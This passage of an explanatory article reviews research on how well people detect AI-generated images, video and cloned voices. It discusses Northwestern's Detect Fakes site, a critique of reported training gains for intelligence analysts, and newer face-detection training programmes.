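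Kamali and colleagues see the need for human selection as a bottleneck for producing convincing fakes in bulk. Groh made a similar point to Kellogg Insight in May 2025: "I don't see a deluge of photorealistic images happening in 2025." But in 21 of the 39 cases, the best of the new images was at least as deceptive as the one the team had chosen. Someone who wanted a single convincing picture would need a dozen or two attempts and enough judgment to pick the best result.

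In *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues analysed about 287,000 answers from more than 12,500 players of Microsoft's "Real or Not" quiz, who were right 62% of the time. These players did best on portraits, the type that Detect Fakes visitors found hardest. The two results are compatible because every Detect Fakes picture includes people, whereas Microsoft's quiz also had natural and urban landscapes, on which players struggled. Viewers have more to check in a face than in a landscape, and more still in a full body or a posed group. The landscapes may also account for much of the gap between the 62% score on Microsoft's quiz and the 75% score on Detect Fakes.

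Accuracy was even lower, at 54%, in Pavão's *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025), which tested 165 people on 120 deliberately difficult cases, with carefully selected Midjourney pictures as the fakes. The title is too sweeping, because the result depends heavily on which pictures the researcher selected.

### The site in late 2026, and newer generators

The start page, Kellogg School of Management's *AI-generated or Real?*, still opens with the image test. Visitors now also say how confident they are, and can explain why they think an image is AI-generated. The page links to a video version and to a voice study called "Same Person or Not?". Groh's team does not appear to have published results from either. Its published image results concern the generators of 2024, so evidence about newer ones has to come from other groups.

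An expert told CBS News in *Can you spot an AI image?* (2026) that the old telltale signs of an AI-generated image, such as distorted fingers and unnatural eyes, have largely disappeared. People can still recognise many AI faces. In *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, Kim and Kim (2026) showed 1,664 people a mix of real photographs and portraits made in July 2025 with ChatGPT-4o and Google's Imagen 3. The average score was 85%, compared with 76% on Detect Fakes, but two thirds of the pictures in the pool were AI-generated, so someone who answered "AI" every time would have scored about 67%.

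Kim and Kim also asked for people's ages, which Detect Fakes does not. Among phone users, accuracy fell by 0.6 points per year of age, or about 24 points between ages 25 and 65. An average over anonymous visitors could hide differences of that size.

Newer generators do not always produce more convincing faces. In *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested 524 people on faces from five generators. Before any training, participants judging single images were right 75% to 82% of the time, depending on the group, when the fakes came from GPT-5, but only 57% to 58% of the time when the fakes came from StyleGAN2, a face generator from 2020. This is probably because StyleGAN2 leaves small local errors, while the newer programs tend to make everyone look flawless, which people notice without being told to.

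This may not carry over to other subjects. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Högemann and colleagues in which people judged landscapes, buildings and interiors, and did substantially worse on images from more advanced generators. Users can also try to remove an over-polished look. Guo's team used the generators' direct output, whereas Groh's team had worked hard on its prompts and added wrinkles. None of these image studies used a generator released in 2026.

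People are closer to guessing on video, at least for some kinds of clip. Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim (2026), in *Synthetic Realities*, used three generators, including Google's Veo 3. Viewers recognised 79% of the clips animated from a still image as fake, but only 43% of those made from a written prompt. They also called 36% of the real clips fake, so they were only slightly more likely to call a text-generated clip fake than a real one. Clips animated from a still image are not always easier to recognise, however. In the test by Shykula and colleagues, the clips that people could not tell from real ones had been made this way.

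*Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) tested material closer to what might do harm. Twenty reviewers judged real and generated videos of crises, with "uncertain" as a third option. They labelled 60% of the generated clips correctly and called 23% of the real ones generated. Wrongly dismissing footage of an actual disaster may do as much damage as believing a fake.

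Northwestern University's *Mapping Computational Personality Rights via Audio Embeddings and Human Perception* addresses a different question from the rest of the site. According to its consent form, participants hear pairs of audio clips, each about ten seconds long, and say whether the same person is speaking in both. One clip may be AI-generated. The study aims to learn how cloned voices affect people's sense of who is talking, partly to inform rules on copying someone's voice.

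Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) ran a similar test in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*. Their listeners took a clone and the real speaker for the same person about 80% of the time. When asked whether a voice was AI-generated, they recognised only about 60% of the fakes. The voice had been people's most useful clue in the political-speech experiments of 2021.

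## Whether the website and later training teach people to spot fakes

Groh's team built Detect Fakes on the hypothesis that people who see deepfakes and practise spotting them will get better at it. In the paired-video, speech and image tests, visitors learn the right answer straight after each guess. On the project page, MIT Media Lab researchers also advise people to look at eight things:

- the face in general, because sophisticated deepfakes almost always alter it
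- the cheeks and forehead, where the skin may be too smooth or wrinkled, or look older or younger than the hair and eyes
- the eyes and eyebrows, where shadows may fall in the wrong places
- glasses, whose glare should change as the person moves
- facial hair, which a program may add or remove unconvincingly
- moles, which may not look real
- blinking, which may be too frequent or too rare
- the lips, whose movements may look unnatural

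Most of these tips suit face swaps but not lip-syncs. In a lip-sync only the mouth is fake, so someone who checks the forehead, glasses, moles and blinking will find nothing wrong. For the site's fake speeches by Biden and Trump, the tip about lips is the only specific one that helps much. None of the eight tips is about the voice, which was the best clue in the 2021 speech experiments.

### Learning by practice alone

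The team already had some evidence for its hypothesis from Deep Angel, its earlier test with pairs of photographs, where one photograph in each pair had an object erased. People who made at least ten guesses were right 78% of the time on the first pair and 88% on the tenth, after which accuracy levelled off. Ten pairs took them 74 seconds on average. Groh and colleagues showed the pictures in random order, so later ones were no easier on average than earlier ones.

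Groh and colleagues describe this as a gain of about one percentage point per guess, but most of it came early. After they adjusted for differences between people and between pictures, accuracy was about 11 points higher on the tenth pair than on the first, and half of that gain had appeared by the second pair. By then visitors had seen only one answer, which can show them what kind of change to look for but can't do much to train them to spot it. A good part of the improvement probably came from people working out what the task was.

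Visitors may also have learned to tell two collections of pictures apart rather than to spot an erased object. The altered pictures came from 440 that users had submitted, and the unaltered ones from a research collection of 5,008, so the two pictures in a pair showed different scenes. In the published version of the paper, Groh and colleagues suggest that people may have been learning which kinds of picture suit this sort of erasure. They also limit their findings to images from their own program.

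They nevertheless argue that if exposure to fakes prepares people for later ones, companies that withhold their generators may leave the public unprepared.

The deepfake video experiments did not support this argument. Groh and colleagues found no detectable improvement over the first ten pairs in the first Detect Fakes experiment (p = 0.112) or over the single videos in the second (p = 0.433). If nobody was learning, a trend as strong as the one in the first experiment would still appear by chance about one time in nine. A gain as large as Deep Angel's would have been hard to miss there, because with 882 people who each saw at least ten pairs, chance would typically move the difference between the first and tenth pair by only about two points. A gain of a point or two could have gone undetected.

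Deepfakes may be harder to learn to spot because the DFDC's organisers used several methods to make them, while a single program altered all of Deep Angel's pictures. The pairs chosen for the first experiment were also hard, at least for software.

In the second experiment, recruited participants became 0.9% more likely to call a video a deepfake with each further video they watched. By the last of their 20 videos, they were about 18% better at catching deepfakes and about 18% worse at recognising real videos, so they had become more suspicious without becoming more accurate overall.

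Visitors to the 2024 image test moved in the opposite direction. Kamali and colleagues report that visitors called 63% of images fake at first, and that this bias shrank after only a few images. Both groups may have been adjusting toward the right proportion of fakes. The recruited participants knew that half of the videos were fake but called only 38% of all the videos fake, so growing more suspicious brought them closer to half. The image visitors started too high and came down as they saw the answers.

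But bias may not explain all of the 63%. Until May 2024 the site did not balance real and AI images, and three quarters of the main collection was AI-generated. Visitors who recognised 76% of AI images and wrongly flagged 26% of real ones would call 63.5% of such a mix fake (0.75 × 76 + 0.25 × 26) without being unusually suspicious. This doesn't explain why the figure fell so quickly, unless the mix also changed, so some of the early suspicion was probably real.

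Learning curves from a public website are hard to interpret because visitors can leave at any time. Suppose that half of the visitors are right 85% of the time, the other half are right 65% of the time, and nobody learns anything. Average accuracy on the first image is 75%. If half of the weaker group leaves before the tenth image and everyone else stays, average accuracy on the tenth is (2 × 85 + 65) / 3, or about 78%, a rise of three points without any learning. If the best visitors leave first, the curve falls instead.

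Kamali and colleagues deal with this by following only people who saw at least ten images, over their first ten. That removes the false trend, but the result applies only to people who chose to stay. The time limits that began with the sixth image also made many pictures harder to judge, which could have hidden an improvement. The recruited participants in the second video experiment give the clearest evidence, because almost all of them judged 20 videos, and they did not get better.

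The researchers' video experiments give little reason to believe their claim, still on the project page, that "with practice, people can build intuition" for what is fake.

### The 2024 guide

In June 2024 the team published a more explicit guide, *How to Distinguish AI-Generated Images from Authentic Photographs* (Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues, 2024). It sorts the signs of an AI-generated image into five categories and illustrates them with 147 AI-generated pictures and 42 real photographs.

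| Category | Example from the guide |
|---|---|
| Anatomical implausibilities | A couple's fingers merge into one another |
| Stylistic artifacts | Hair looks windswept while everything else is still |
| Functional implausibilities | A staircase has more steps on one side of a man than on the other |
| Violations of physics | A man in short sleeves has a reflection in long sleeves |
| Sociocultural implausibilities | People wear bathing suits at a funeral |

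Visitors' comments on the image test suggest that such a lesson could be useful. About 61% of the comments mentioned anatomy, and only 21% mentioned objects that couldn't work. Yet the researchers found such functional flaws in 59% of the 218 images that had fooled more than a fifth of viewers, and anatomical flaws in 51%. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the comments also covered easier images with obviously malformed hands. But viewers improved most on functional flaws when they had longer to look, which also suggests that people miss them at first.

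The guide includes real photographs as a warning, because many of them show the same signs. In one, Joe Biden's eyes look black and hollow because of the low resolution. In another, a Ukrainian soldier wears a suspicious-looking band of blue tape on his arm, which Ukrainian forces used to identify one another. Kamali and colleagues tell readers to look for several signs before deciding, and they accept that some images are too ambiguous to judge without more information.

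### Training intelligence analysts

The team then tested whether a lesson based on the guide works. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images*, Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026) trained 32 analysts employed by the US government in 2024. Each analyst judged 40 images from the Detect Fakes collection, attended a 30-minute remote presentation, and then judged 40 others from the collection, with no time limit on individual images. The presentation showed 50 AI-generated images and seven real ones.

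The researchers divided the test images into two sets, A and B. They randomly assigned some analysts to see A before the training and B after it, and the others to see B first and A second, partly so that an easier second set wouldn't be mistaken for a benefit of training. For each set, they could then compare analysts who had already had the training with analysts who hadn't.

Kamali and colleagues report that training raised accuracy by 9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 15.4) from 72%, based on 2,544 judgments. They report a gain of 14 points on real images and 4 on AI-generated ones, and conclude that the training mainly helped analysts recognise real photographs.

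These figures don't measure the effect of training. The regression coefficients in the paper give the following accuracies:

| | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 72% | 68% |
| After training | 78% | 73% |

After training, accuracy was 6 points higher on set A and 5 points higher on set B, an average gain of about 5.5 points. The reported 9 points is the difference between the two groups' improvements. Analysts who went from set B to set A improved by 10 points, and those who went from A to B improved by 1. Both groups had the training, so subtracting one improvement from the other cancels its effect. That leaves the difference in difficulty between the sets, counted twice because one group moved to easier images and the other to harder ones. Neither group reached the 82% that the researchers give as the predicted accuracy after training.

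The same correction reverses the finding about real images. After the correction, the average gain was about 3 points on real images and 8 on AI-generated ones. Other results in the paper are consistent with the corrected figures. Analysts with no experience of digital forensics improved by 9.2 points, those with less than a year by 5.4, and those with more than a year by 2.0, for an average of 5.5.

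The researchers' signal detection analysis avoids the problem. In that analysis, d′, which measures how well people tell the two kinds of image apart, rose by 0.36 (p = 0.003). The improvement is therefore unlikely to be luck, but it was smaller than reported. It seems to have come mostly from catching more fakes, because the analysts became slightly more inclined to answer "AI", though that shift could be chance. They should have become less inclined to answer "AI" if the training had mostly helped them recognise real photographs.

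The training may not explain all of the change either. Every analyst had the lesson between the two tests, so the design can't separate the effect of the lesson from the effect of practice at judging 40 images, though it does account for differences between the image sets. Practice had no detectable effect on accuracy in the video experiments, so it may not account for much here, but a comparison group that took both tests without the lesson would have shown how much it contributed.

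The test also favoured the lesson, because the same team had used the same three programs to make the test images and most of the examples in the slides, and five of the test images appeared in the slides. The researchers tested the analysts immediately after the lesson, so the experiment doesn't show whether the benefit lasts. It also doesn't show whether the benefit extends to newer generators.

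The analysts' optional comments did become more specific after the training. Before it, they tended to name a body part or write that something looked off. Afterwards, one pointed out that "chair seats don't levitate, usually", and another that doors don't open into empty space. But the analysts wrote 250 comments before the training and only 115 after it, so those who still commented may have been the more attentive ones.

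### Other ways of training

Kamali and colleagues contrast their result with earlier training that made people more suspicious of real images. In a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, training improved people's recognition of AI-generated portraits by nearly 20 points but lowered their accuracy on real ones by 5. With equal numbers of each, that is a net gain of about 7 points, slightly more than the analysts' corrected gain. But there is no sign that the analyst training made people worse at recognising real photographs.

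Examples seem to teach people to spot fakes better than rules do. Kamali and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Bray, Johnson and Kleinberg in which written checklists of visual clues, without pictures or feedback, did not significantly improve detection. The project page's eight tips are also a written checklist, so they may not help much either. In a 2026 comparison of five short lessons by Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel, the most effective lesson pointed out artifacts in example images.

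Some AI-generated faces remain very hard to identify as fake, even after training with examples and feedback. *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* (Gray, Davis and colleagues, 2025) compared trained people with separate untrained groups. Some participants were super-recognisers, people with an exceptional ability to recognise faces. Super-recognisers and ordinary participants improved by a similar amount with training, but ordinary participants still scored only 51% afterwards and super-recognisers 64%, according to the University of Leeds' *Learning to spot AI generated faces*.

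Dawel, George and colleagues (2026), in *Training humans to detect AI-generated faces*, argue that training people to find specific artifacts has largely failed, and they drew attention to overall impressions instead. University of Victoria's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in battle against deepfake fraud* lists the six qualities they used: distinctiveness, memorability, proportionality, symmetry, attractiveness and expressiveness. The reasoning, according to Scientific American, is that generators build faces from patterns shared by millions of pictures, so their faces tend towards the average and look a little too balanced and generic.

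All 45 participants improved on faces they hadn't seen in training, and average accuracy nearly doubled. Dawel and colleagues also tested people twice without training, a check the analyst experiment lacked, and found that practice did not explain the gains.

A second programme, DISCERN-AI, uses similar ideas. University of Southampton's *Researchers help people detect AI faces* (2026) describes a 15-to-20-minute session that teaches people that well-proportioned, familiar-looking faces are more likely to be AI-generated and memorable ones more likely to be real. In tests with over 600 participants, trained people caught more fakes and raised fewer false alarms than an untrained comparison group, and the training still worked in a surprise test 20 days later.

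These results are stronger evidence for training than the analyst experiment, but the gains may not carry over to the pictures on Detect Fakes. Accuracy can nearly double only if it starts at about 50% or lower, and the Southampton participants began below chance. People who do worse than guessing are misreading a clue, such as taking good proportions as a sign that a face is real, so telling them to reverse it can greatly improve their accuracy at once. Visitors to Detect Fakes were already right about three times in four, so they had no such mistake to correct.

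The programmes also give conflicting advice. The Southampton team tells people to disregard smooth skin, while the 2024 guide lists waxy, glossy skin among its stylistic artifacts. Both pieces of advice may be right for the images they were based on, since different generators leave different signs. A learner who applies advice based on one generator to images from another could become worse at spotting fakes.

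### Do the lessons go out of date?

Groh has promoted this kind of AI literacy beyond academic journals. The project page lists coverage of the team's work by *Science*, the BBC, *The Wall Street Journal*, *The New York Times* and NPR, among others. In Kellogg Insight's *To Spot AI Fakes, a Little Training Goes a Long Way* (2026), Groh argues that people can get better at telling real from fake. He would like rules on when creators must disclose that an image is fake, but policymakers haven't introduced them, so he thinks people need to build the skill themselves. He also worries about lessons that leave people thinking everything is fake.

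Kamali and colleagues warn in their guide that its tips may stop working as generators improve, because the features they point out may disappear. Garbled lettering was already disappearing in one of their examples. They asked three generators for an image of a girl in a Northwestern sweatshirt. A model from 2023 garbled the lettering, a newer one left out a single letter, and another spelled the name correctly in an unusual font.

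Groh says people should keep experimenting with the generators. "You start to see the limitations," he told Kellogg Insight. Earlier in 2026 he had ChatGPT make two pictures of a man, one with a guitar beside Bruce Springsteen and one on a tennis court with Federer and Nadal. They looked convincing at first, but the markers on the guitar's neck were in the wrong places and the racket strings were warped. The 2024 guide had also warned about guitar and racket strings, so at least some of its advice was still useful two years later. However, Groh is an expert and knew the pictures were fake, so his example doesn't show how often an ordinary viewer would notice such flaws in an image of unknown origin.

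Regular experimenting may keep someone's list of flaws up to date, but it doesn't solve the problem of recognising real photographs. Groh points out that a flaw can show that an image is fake, whereas a real image has only "the absence of artifacts". That absence proves less as generators leave fewer flaws. To get around this, analysts in the training also checked whether an image contained anything that AI tends to be incapable of producing, but that list gets shorter as generators improve.
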